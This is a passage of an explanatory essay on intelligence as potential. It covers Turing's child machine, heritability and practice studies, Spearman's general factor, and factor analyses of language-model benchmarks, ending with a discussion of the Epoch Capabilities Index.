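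Even if testers could measure the trunk, it would be a poor model of potential. Packing a trunk leaves less room in it, whereas learning often makes it easier to learn more. Neural networks show another problem, because they have an almost literal volume. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills 140 gigabytes, and so does an untrained network of the same design, whose weights are random numbers. Size limits how much a network can store, but it doesn't measure how well the network would learn.

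Another difficulty is that potential may depend on how much time an agent has left. If potential is whatever an agent could still become in that time, nearly every child has more potential than nearly every adult simply because children are younger. If intelligence were potential in this sense, a professor would become less intelligent on the day she caught a fatal disease. To avoid this, we would have to compare agents over the same length of time, for example by what each could learn in ten years of good health.

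### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing proposed building a "child machine", a program that simulated a child's mind and could then be educated, partly because he thought this would be quicker than programming an adult mind directly. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in his conversation test. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need about fifty years to write a program that size, if they discarded none of their work.

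Turing divided the history of an adult mind into its initial state, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the initial state was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make something similar easy to program. But he also considered a child machine with a complete system of logic built in.

Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. Experimenters would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as its hereditary material, changes to the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it should be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

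Teaching by reward and punishment alone would be slow, since each reward or punishment conveys very little information. Turing imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing and getting a blow for every wrong guess. So the machine would also need to understand instructions in some language. He had taught a simple child machine of his own a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

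Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, argue that no machine could pass Turing's test as first built, because the test involves repeated interaction in which the machine has to adapt to human conversation. If they are right, we can't infer a child machine's test results from its initial state, however good its design.

Turing's plan suggests a way to compare potential without a theory of what potential is. We can give two child machines the same education and see which turns out better. The education is hard to choose, because a machine that does best with lessons in plain language may do worst with rewards and punishments. No single course of teaching will be fair to every design.

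### Why "it could be programmed to do anything" is not enough

Turing also made an argument that could make all such comparisons pointless. In 1936 he described a universal machine, which can carry out the procedure of any other computing machine when given a description of it. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. So if any program produces an ability, any universal computer with enough memory could have that ability by running the program.

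If a machine's potential is whatever someone could program it to do, all universal computers have the same potential. An old laptop with enough storage could run any program that the largest data centre can, though more slowly. In *Cognitive Development and Potential*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) asks whether a universal machine could acquire any ability if properly "educated", ignoring speed. He also asks whether the same is true of human beings, since they are in a way universal machines too. A person can follow any program by hand, given enough paper and patience.

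One could resist this conclusion by denying that being programmable is a kind of potential. McGinn, in *Potentiality*, distinguishes potential from possibility. Someone with a talent for the piano may have no chance of becoming a concert pianist because there are no pianos where she lives. Someone else may lack the talent, and therefore the potential, but it could still be possible for him to become a concert pianist through suitable brain surgery. Loading a finished program into a computer is a lot like the surgery, because whoever wrote the program has already done the work of acquiring the ability.

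That doesn't completely solve the problem, since someone could load a learning program instead and let the computer learn for itself, but then it matters how long the learning takes. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors could do about 11 billion arithmetic operations a second. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or about 6 × 10^24 operations. Even with unlimited memory, Deep Blue would need about 18 million years to train the model, and then roughly 12 seconds per token to run it. Deep Blue could in principle learn to hold a conversation, but this wouldn't matter to anyone choosing between machines.

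Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, build speed into the concept. They note that people usually use "potential ability" for how quick and how likely the process of attaining an ability is, and they give definitions for several kinds of machine, in which potential depends on the environments that a machine may encounter. A simplified formula, which is not theirs, shows how these parts fit together:

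potential by time t = Σ w(e) p(t, e)

Here p(t, e) is the probability that a machine acquires the ability within time t in environment e, and w(e) is the share of cases in which it is in that environment. Suppose two machines are learning to translate, either with a teacher or from raw text alone.

| Probability of success | With a teacher | From raw text |
|---|---|---|
| Machine R, within a month | 0.8 | 0 |
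| Machine S, within a month | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Machine R, within a year | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Machine S, within a year | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If half of the machines get teachers, R has more potential over a month, by 0.40 to 0.15, but S has more over a year, by 0.65 to 0.50. If four fifths get teachers, R is ahead over a year too, by 0.74 to 0.68. So a claim that one machine has more potential than another is incomplete without a deadline and an assumption about how likely each environment is. These likelihoods are weights, and they raise the same problem as the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure. A machine that learns at least as well as another in every likely environment, by every deadline, has more potential whichever weights we choose.

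Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also define permanent and temporal potentials separately, as they did in an earlier report, *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (2012). Some such distinction is necessary for language models, because they can reach the same skill repeatedly without keeping it.

Potential is close to aptitude when the deadline is short and there is little teaching, and closer to the highest level a machine can ever reach when the deadline is very long. People who disagree about whether a slow learner has much potential may have different deadlines in mind.

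### The gift view and heritability

None of this explains why one agent has more potential than another. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics", thought that human beings differ in potential mostly because of inheritance. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he collected evidence that the relatives of eminent men were eminent far more often than other people. The obvious objection is that families also share money, schools and influential friends.

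The English psychologist Cyril Burt defined intelligence as "innate, general, cognitive ability". The three adjectives are separate claims, and only "innate" concerns the view of intelligence as a gift. A gift for music might be innate without being general, and a general ability to learn could come from good early teaching.

People who defend the gift view often cite heritability, which is easy to misunderstand. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences between its members:

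heritability = genetic variance / total variance

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. Suppose in some country 135 of this goes with genetic differences and 90 with everything else. The heritability of IQ is then 135/225, or 0.6. This doesn't mean 60% of each person's intelligence comes from their genes, which would make no more sense than asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. If homes and schools became more alike, so that the 90 fell to 30, heritability would rise to 135/165, or about 0.82, without any change in people's genes.

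In *The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly from childhood to young adulthood* (2010), Haworth and colleagues combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and estimated heritability at 41% at age nine, 55% at twelve and 66% at seventeen. Estimates like these come from comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation. They don't depend on Burt's twin data, which psychologists stopped trusting after Leon Kamin pointed out that the correlations stayed the same to three decimal places as the sample grew.

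The twin studies are good evidence that genetic differences contribute to differences in test scores, but weaker evidence for a gift in the sense of a ready-made ability. A child who inherits a liking for books may score well because she reads a lot, so that her genes affect her score through learning. High heritability also doesn't make a trait unchangeable. Average height has risen in many countries, though height is highly heritable. Differences between groups may have nothing to do with genes even when differences within each group do. If a farmer sows the same mixture of seeds in a rich field and a poor one, the plants within each field may differ mainly because of their genes, while the average difference between the fields comes entirely from the soil.

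Kenny distinguishes whether someone inherits a particular IQ from how people inherit intelligence at all. Heritability concerns only the first question. Almost everyone has the capacity to learn a language, and a capacity that didn't vary between people would have no heritability to measure, however much it depended on genes. So an infant may have a gift that a kitten lacks even if no infant is more gifted than another.

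### Talent and practice

Research on experts tests the gift view differently, by comparing what people achieve with how much they practise. In *Innate Talents: Reality or Myth?* (1998), Michael Howe, Jane Davidson and John Sloboda argued that early experience, opportunity, training and practice explain excellence better than innate talent does. Their main evidence included a study of 257 young people who had learned musical instruments. The most successful progressed faster through the graded examinations, but they also practised much more, and needed about as many hours of practice for each grade as everyone else.

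This counts against the view that talent is ease of learning, but it isn't conclusive. Pupils who find an instrument very hard may give up before the later examinations, so those who remain would be more alike than beginners are. Enjoying practice enough to do so much of it could also be partly innate.

A 1993 study by Anders Ericsson and two colleagues reported that the best violin students at a Berlin academy had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by the age of 18. Good students had practised for about 5,300 hours, and future music teachers for about 3,400. Ericsson took this as evidence that what matters is deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve particular parts of a performance.

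Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald then combined 88 studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014). They found that practice accounted for very different shares of the variation in performance:

| Field | Variation accounted for by deliberate practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
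| Professions | Less than 1% |

Ericsson and Kyle Harwell replied in 2019 that many of these studies had counted activities that weren't deliberate practice. Using only studies that met the original definition, they put the figure at 29%, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurement. Also in 2019, Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study with stricter controls. Practice accounted for 26% of the variation, compared with 48% in the original, and the best students had not practised more than the good ones.

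Practice seems to matter a lot in music and games, but it doesn't explain everything. The remainder can't all be credited to talent, because it also includes the quality of the teaching, the age at which people started, luck and errors in measurement. The figure of less than 1% for professions may reflect the difficulty of measuring practice and performance in an office more than the role of talent.

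Practice can itself be partly a gift. In *Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (2014), Miriam Mosing and colleagues studied about 10,500 Swedish twins and estimated that 40% to 70% of the variation in how much they practised music was heritable. Identical twins who had practised more than their co-twins were no better at telling pitches, melodies and rhythms apart. These tests measured listening rather than playing, and learning to play an instrument does require practice. But the results make it hard to divide a musician's success neatly into what she was given and what she earned.

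### What is given and what is learned in a machine

Separating what is given from what is learned might seem easier in machines, because engineers know what they put in. A neural network's design and random initial weights are given, while nearly all of a language model's knowledge comes from its training data.

However, we can't credit a fixed share of a model's success to its design, because how much a design helps depends on the data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) compared two designs for recognising images. Engineers build into a convolutional network the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in a picture. A transformer, the design behind most language models, has to learn this from examples. After training on about 1.3 million images, the transformers did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size.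 After training on as many as 300 million, they did as well or better. The convolutional network's gift, its built-in assumption, gave it a lead only when there were fewer images to learn from, so which design has more potential depends on how many images a developer can get.

Copying makes the distinction harder to apply. Developers often start a new system from the weights of an existing model and train it a little further. If the existing model is fluent in French, the new system starts out fluent too. It has done nothing to earn this, so its French fits the definition of a gift, even though the earlier model had to learn it. Human beings have no real equivalent, since children are not born knowing the languages their parents learned. The closest comparison may be inherited money, which is a gift to the heir even though somebody once earned it. Whether a machine's ability is given or learned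 therefore depends on when we take that machine to have begun, as did the classification of pretraining under Chollet's formula.

Kenny criticises philosophers who treat a power as a thing that could pass from one owner to another. He compares them to a witch in a Hans Christian Andersen story who takes an old woman's gift of the gab and gives it to a water-butt. A developer who copies a model's weights copies what Kenny would call the vehicle of its capabilities, though this can look like transferring the capabilities themselves. The new system has the same capabilities only if it also has suitable hardware and software to use the weights. Training one model on another's answers looks more like teaching, and the pupil may pick up only some of the teacher's abilities.

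### Whether pretraining resembles evolution or schooling

AI researchers disagree about which part of a human life, or of human prehistory, pretraining corresponds to. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compared it to evolution in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, before it has had time to learn how, because evolution built that ability in. Karpathy doesn't know how to repeat evolution on a computer, but imitating documents from the internet also produces a starting point with a lot built in, so he calls pretraining "crappy evolution".

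Patel objected that evolution gives us very little knowledge. He put the information in human DNA at about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution seems to have given us a way of learning, which each person uses to acquire knowledge during life. The 70-billion-weight model would need almost fifty times as much storage as Patel's figure for DNA. Pretraining seems more like a very long education than like evolution, because it fills the model with facts about subjects from chemistry to football.

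Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining does two separate things. It gives the model knowledge, and it develops the internal procedures that let the model learn within a conversation. He suspects the knowledge sometimes hinders models because they rely on it too much, and he would like to remove most of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". The result would be much closer than today's models to what evolution gives a newborn.

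Patel also pointed out that models take in information very differently during training and during a conversation. His example, a 70-billion-weight model, has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token of training text. During a conversation, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection of a book read a year ago, and the conversation to having the chapter open in front of you. The figures fit this comparison, but they measure storage rather than learning, and storing more of a text doesn't necessarily mean understanding it better.

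Karpathy doubted that people use much reinforcement learning, meaning learning from rewards, for intellectual tasks. Zvi disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because he finds that he predicts other people and himself better when he assumes that they do. The computer scientists Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed want to move away from imitation altogether. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that they have founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience rather than from people. It would be much easier to separate what such an agent was given from what it had learned.

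Turing's scheme suggests that pretraining is more like schooling than evolution. His "hereditary material" was the structure of the machine, and he expected experimenters to improve it by trying one structure after another and keeping those that learned well. AI researchers still do this when they test new designs, so the closest thing to evolution in AI is probably the history of those designs. Pretraining, like schooling, happens to one learner at a time and uses text written by people who already knew things. Karpathy is still right about the result, because everything in a finished model's weights is there before a conversation starts, however it got there.

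A language model's advantage over an untrained network may come entirely from training, so it would be odd to call the model more gifted. The model can still have more potential over the next hour, because it can learn from an explanation and the untrained network can't.

### The gift as a justification for rank

The idea of inborn intelligence has had consequences well outside psychology. Galton wanted to breed people for ability and character and to reduce the number of the "less endowed". He placed the British and other northern Europeans at the top of human development. In *Intelligence, Destiny and Education* (2006), the philosopher John White traces Galton's influence on English schools. He argues that Burt's belief in an intellectual ceiling for each child helped to justify sorting pupils into separate tracks and later separate schools.

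In the United States the consequences were worse. The psychologist Henry Goddard used intelligence tests to declare 3% of the population "feebleminded", and favoured segregating and even sterilising them. According to figures quoted in *Education without intelligence* (Gatley, 2025), 33 states passed laws permitting sterilisation, and institutions sterilised more than 60,000 men and women, many of whom did not know what was happening to them.

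In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Cave argues that "intelligent" came to suggest "entitled to power" because men of the ruling classes had long claimed the right to rule on the grounds of superior intelligence. He thinks this association still affects people's hopes and fears about intelligent machines.

This history gives us reason to be suspicious of weak evidence for inherited differences in ability, because many who accepted such evidence had something to gain from it. But a belief can be useful to people in power and still be true, so the history doesn't show that there are no such differences. It does expose a gap in the argument for rank, since a gift is by definition unearned and it is hard to see why one should entitle anybody to a better life.

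Jane Gatley argues that teachers should avoid the word "intelligence", much as they avoid "stupid", and should not test for it. In her view, a concept is defective for education if it is bad for the pupil or for society. She grants that schools use intelligence tests for worthwhile purposes, to select applicants and find out who needs support, but she thinks the tests serve both purposes badly. Low scores hurt children's self-esteem, and dyslexic pupils need help whatever their IQ.

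The tests also partly reflect what children are used to. In a 1979 study, English children did better than Zambian children at a task using pen and paper, while Zambian children did better when the same task used wire, which was more familiar to them. Neither group did better with clay, which was equally unfamiliar to both.

Gatley considers replacing the tests with Hand's concept of an aptitude for theory, which teachers would judge by watching pupils learn. She rejects this because teachers have prejudices too, and are likely to treat a child worse if they think the child is unintelligent. She also discusses the philosopher Catherine Malabou, who sees intelligence as a changing process that belongs to communities rather than individuals. Malabou's view avoids labelling any child, but it doesn't help a school decide which children need extra lessons.

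She proposes asking only how good a pupil is at particular things. If an intelligence test predicts low grades for a student who wants to study medicine, a teacher can do little except suggest more modest ambitions. But if the student has done badly in a science test, the teacher and student can talk about what went wrong and how to improve.

The contrast is a little unfair to the intelligence test. A science mark can discourage a student too, and it also reflects money, schooling and help at home, perhaps more than an intelligence test does. Measuring only present competence may also miss Hand's able underachiever. Gatley replies that education is how we find out what someone could become. This works better for a pupil who already has a place at a good school than for one who needs somebody to notice her potential before she can get in.

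Gatley limits her case to education, and she thinks enforcing it through policy would be heavy-handed. She makes no claim about other uses of the concept, and she objects to Malabou's version partly because it would stop us from discussing whether a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a cow.

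## Whether one general ability lies behind many performances

Pupils who do well in French tend to do well in mathematics too, and people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on almost any other that psychologists have tried. This pattern is called the positive manifold, and many psychologists have taken it as evidence of one general ability. Gatley wants teachers to ask only how good a pupil is at particular things, but this would ignore the connection between marks in different subjects.

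### Spearman's finding

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared how schoolchildren did in different subjects. He used correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls. These are some of his results:

| | French | Mathematics | Music |
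|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | | | 0.51 |

Every correlation is positive, even the one between mathematics and music. To explain this, Spearman proposed that each result depends on a general factor, g, which affects all the tests, and a specific factor that affects only that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.54.

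We can check this without knowing the loadings. There are three ways to divide the four subjects into two pairs. For each way, we multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. Each product should contain all four loadings exactly once, so the three products should be equal:

- classics with French, and mathematics with music: 0.83 × 0.51 = 0.42
- classics with mathematics, and French with music: 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40
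- classics with music, and French with mathematics: 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42

The agreement is impressive, but later data often failed this check. Cyril Burt and others found that some pairs of tests correlated more strongly than a single factor allowed, and Spearman reluctantly accepted the existence of "group factors" shared by only some tests. Many psychologists now arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and learned knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

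### Extracting a factor from three tests

Suppose a large group of people takes three tests, and the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.5. We standardise the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance measures how spread out the scores are. The total variance of the three tests is then 3.

Next, we look for the weighted sum of the tests on which people differ most. We consider only weights whose squares add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variance just by using bigger weights. The winning sum is the first principal component. All three tests are related in the same way here, so the best weights are equal. Adding the three scores gives a variance of 3 from the tests themselves, plus 0.5 for each of the six ways of taking one test and then another. Requiring the squared weights to add up to 1 divides the result by 3:

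variance of the first component = (3 + 6 × 0.5) / 3 = 2

The first component therefore accounts for 2/3 of the total variance, and the other two account for 1/6 each. One of these two contrasts the first test with the second, and the other contrasts both of those tests with the third.

In general, if k tests all correlate at r, the first component carries a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance in scores. With three unrelated tests it still explains a third, because the three components have equal shares that add up to the whole. A percentage from a few tests can therefore look more impressive than it is.

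Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that part of each score is specific to the test or due to chance, and models only what the tests have in common. In our example, each test has a loading of about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so the general factor accounts for 50% of the variance in the same scores instead of 67%.

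If all the correlations between tests are positive, the first component always gives every test a positive weight. Finding a general component therefore shows only that the tests correlate, not why they do.

### A general factor describes a group

A general factor, like heritability, describes how the members of a group differ from one another, so it makes no sense to say that two thirds of the accountant's ability is general and one third specific. If the group consisted of exact copies of her, their scores would differ only by luck and there would be no general factor, though each copy could reason as well as she does now.

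The choice of group can also create a general factor where there was none. Suppose four trained models take a test in mathematics and a test in law. One scores 60 on both, another scores 80 on both, a third scores 60 in mathematics and 80 in law, and the fourth scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in law. The correlation between the tests is zero. If we add four untrained networks that score 0 on both tests, the correlation among all eight is 0.96.

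In a group of specialized systems, being good at one task would go with being bad at others. Deep Blue is superb at chess but cannot translate, and a program that only translates cannot play chess. Studies that find a general factor in AI almost always look at language models, whose developers train them to do many things. Their results describe how those models differ and may not apply to machines in general.

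### A summary or a cause

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, which is only a statistical regularity, from psychological g, which is something inside a person that makes all their scores go up or down. People often talk as if g were the psychological kind. Psychometric g is like a consumer price index, which summarises how prices move and may help us predict the price of bread, but doesn't make bread expensive.

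There is strong evidence that g is a useful summary of test scores. According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores, and g predicts success at school and at work. Different sets of tests also give nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95. But these findings don't establish whether g is a cause. Two well-made price indexes would also agree with each other and predict what people pay, without causing those prices. Tests that draw on overlapping abilities could also correlate without any general cause.

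To show that g is a cause, researchers would have to identify it with something they can measure without using the test scores. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy. Others have suggested the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, or a network linking particular brain regions. Researchers would then have to change the proposed cause and see whether scores changed in proportion to each test's loading on g. If a drug raises g by one standard deviation, a test with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 0.8 standard deviations and a test with a loading of 0.4 by 0.4. If only the second test improves, the drug isn't acting through g.

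Experiments like this are difficult to run on people and often unethical. They should be easier with neural networks, because researchers can train many copies, change one thing at a time and switch off parts of a trained network. So far, most studies of a general factor in AI have only analysed existing scores.

### Factor studies of language models

In these studies, models take the place of people and benchmarks take the place of mental tests. For one of the largest, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for freely available models. They removed near-duplicates until 591 remained, which was sensible because people often make dozens of slightly different versions of the same model.

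Ilić and Gignac expected to find separate factors for reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge, as in a leading theory of human abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that no model of that kind fitted the scores acceptably, but that a model with a general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge did. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless concluded that the scores were evidence of achievement rather than intelligence, a distinction that matters most to people who think of intelligence as ease of learning.

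Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks and found a single factor on which every benchmark loaded above 0.76. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Kearns used 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 groups of tasks from one benchmark, including logic puzzles and sarcasm detection.

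| Study | Models | Tests | Carried by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of the variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 groups of tasks | 72% of the variance that the tasks have in common |

These percentages are higher than the usual ones for people, but they come from different methods and different numbers of tests, so the order of the studies in the table means little. If Krakauer's five benchmarks had correlated with each other at only 0.5, the first component would still have accounted for 60% of the variance.

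Not every study has found a single factor. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, though they analysed only 29 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes conflicting results like these partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades working out which tests cover human abilities, and the right set for AI may be different.

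Haznitrama and colleagues also have some evidence that the choice of benchmarks matters. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: finding the missing piece of a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. A model's average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks. But when the pattern puzzles came as images, scores on them correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Ten models are too few to be confident, but this suggests that a set of benchmarks with more visual puzzles might have given a weaker general factor.

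### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, leaving out the science benchmark.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers at first all trained larger networks on more data. Later they began to specialise, for instance in long chains of reasoning or tool use, so models stopped improving at everything together.

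The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this. With only four models, even unrelated scores on four tests would put about 60% of the variance on the first component on average. Krakauer acknowledges that his check against random data can't be applied to this period. The fall from 92% to 80% is a little more convincing, because both figures are well above what chance would produce. But it also depends on a handful of models, and it may have happened because the best models were getting close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by 2024. When most scores are between 90 and 95, luck and errors in the answer key account for more of the differences, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities haven't changed.

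Krakauer also removed the general component from all five benchmarks and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were now negative, with an average of −0.24, and he took this to mean that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. But most of this result follows from the arithmetic of removing the component, which is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders then have to add up to zero, so if one is high, others must be low. If all five benchmarks were equally related to one another, the correlations between the remainders would be exactly −0.25.

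The exceptions were competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which still had a correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming, which had one of 0.53. Models may therefore differ in at least two ways beyond their general level, much as people do in the hierarchy of human abilities.

### Release dates, size and training data

If psychologists tested children aged three to eighteen and ignored their ages, they would find a very large general factor, because older children do better at nearly everything. Studies of AI have a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, warns that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

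We can test this explanation by comparing each model with others of its own age. Krakauer estimated each model's expected score from its release date, and analysed only how far its actual score was above or below that. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So release date explains part of the general factor in this group, but not most of it. Models that score higher than expected for their release date in programming tend to do so in science too.

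Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor. Larger models usually do better, and Kearns argues that the factor is an "illusory" capability that stands in for the number of weights. Size accounts for about 47% of the differences between models on the largest factor. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between groups of tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still fairly high.

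Kearns's main argument is that the dominant factor disappears in a better statistical model, one that controls for size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near full marks. This model produces two large factors, which account for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But a version that keeps the curve without controlling for size produces almost the same two factors, at 41% and 37%, so the split seems to come from the curve rather than from controlling for size.

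The general factor could be real even if size explains it, because size could give a model a general ability that helps it with many tasks. Kearns says the study can't establish causes. A better test would be to train networks of several sizes and designs on the same text, then compare only networks of the same size. If the correlations disappeared, size would be enough to explain them; otherwise, something else would have to be making some designs better across the tasks.

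The third possibility is training data. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that their scores might correlate for this reason rather than because of how they work. But what all models have in common can't explain why some do better than others. Those differences have to come from how much text each developer collects, how good it is, and how long the model trains on it. A developer with more text probably has more about chemistry, law and programming, so scores in all three would rise together even if each subject drew on completely separate knowledge.

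Researchers could test this by training some networks on extra chemistry, others on extra law, and others on both or neither. If extra chemistry improved only the chemistry scores, the correlations among existing models would reflect the training data developers chose. If it also improved scores in law and programming, the networks would be learning something more general.

Developers also know which benchmarks people care about and may train for all of them. Tests that nobody could have prepared for, such as the secret ARC-AGI games, help detect this.

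### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whatever explains the correlations, they are strong enough for people to use. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups the benchmarks under coding, mathematics, work as an agent, knowledge and writing.

A simple average wouldn't work, because few models have taken the same benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a solution from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

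score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

For example, suppose every slope is 0.1. Model A scores 50% on a medium benchmark and has not been tested on a hard one. Model B scores 75% on the medium benchmark and 20% on the hard one. B's capability must be about 11 points above A's, and the hard benchmark must be about 14 points above B. The hard benchmark is therefore about 25 points above A, so A should score about 8% on it. Any number of other models can be placed on the same scale, as long as enough benchmarks connect them.

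The zero and unit of Epoch's scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. As with temperatures in Celsius, we can compare differences on this scale but not ratios, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. On November 11, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The record rose 13 points in about five months, while the two models used to set the scale are 20 points and about fourteen months apart.

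We can also use the formula to work out what a five-point lead means in practice, which depends on the benchmark. Two of Epoch's examples, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The last row is for an imaginary benchmark whose difficulty is halfway between the two models.

| | Difficulty | Slope | Expected at 169 | Expected at 174 |
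|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 87% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Imaginary benchmark | 171.5 | 0.21 | 37% | 63% |

The same five-point gap could be obvious on a hard benchmark but not show up on an easy one. A one-point lead, like the one in June, may not mean anything. Epoch publishes a range of plausible values for each model, and Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that combined leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise.

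### How much one number can tell us

The index fits the data well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents an early version, based on 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this version explained 81% of the differences on average. Epoch AI also found that the median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. If subjects like coding and mathematics were largely separate abilities, we would expect a bigger gap.

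The number doesn't seem to depend much on which benchmarks go into it either. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions, similar to the agreement between different sets of human tests. Some of the correlation arises because the models span a period of rapid progress, so newer ones score higher on both indices.

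All this makes the index a good summary. If we know only that one model is at 150 and another at 130, we should bet on the first at almost any benchmark of suitable difficulty. But Ho and colleagues assumed a single number for simplicity, and say that capabilities can't really be reduced to one. Their formula gives each model a single ability score, so it would have produced a ranking even if the benchmarks had been unrelated. The evidence for a general factor is that the predictions are accurate, but as before, part of that accuracy may instead come from release dates, size and data.

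Models can differ in real ways even when the fit is good. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham examined what remained after removing the main component and found a second one, which he named "Claudiness". A model with a lot of it is strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Two models with the same ECI may therefore have very different strengths, and someone who needs help with photographs could do better with a model that ranks lower overall.

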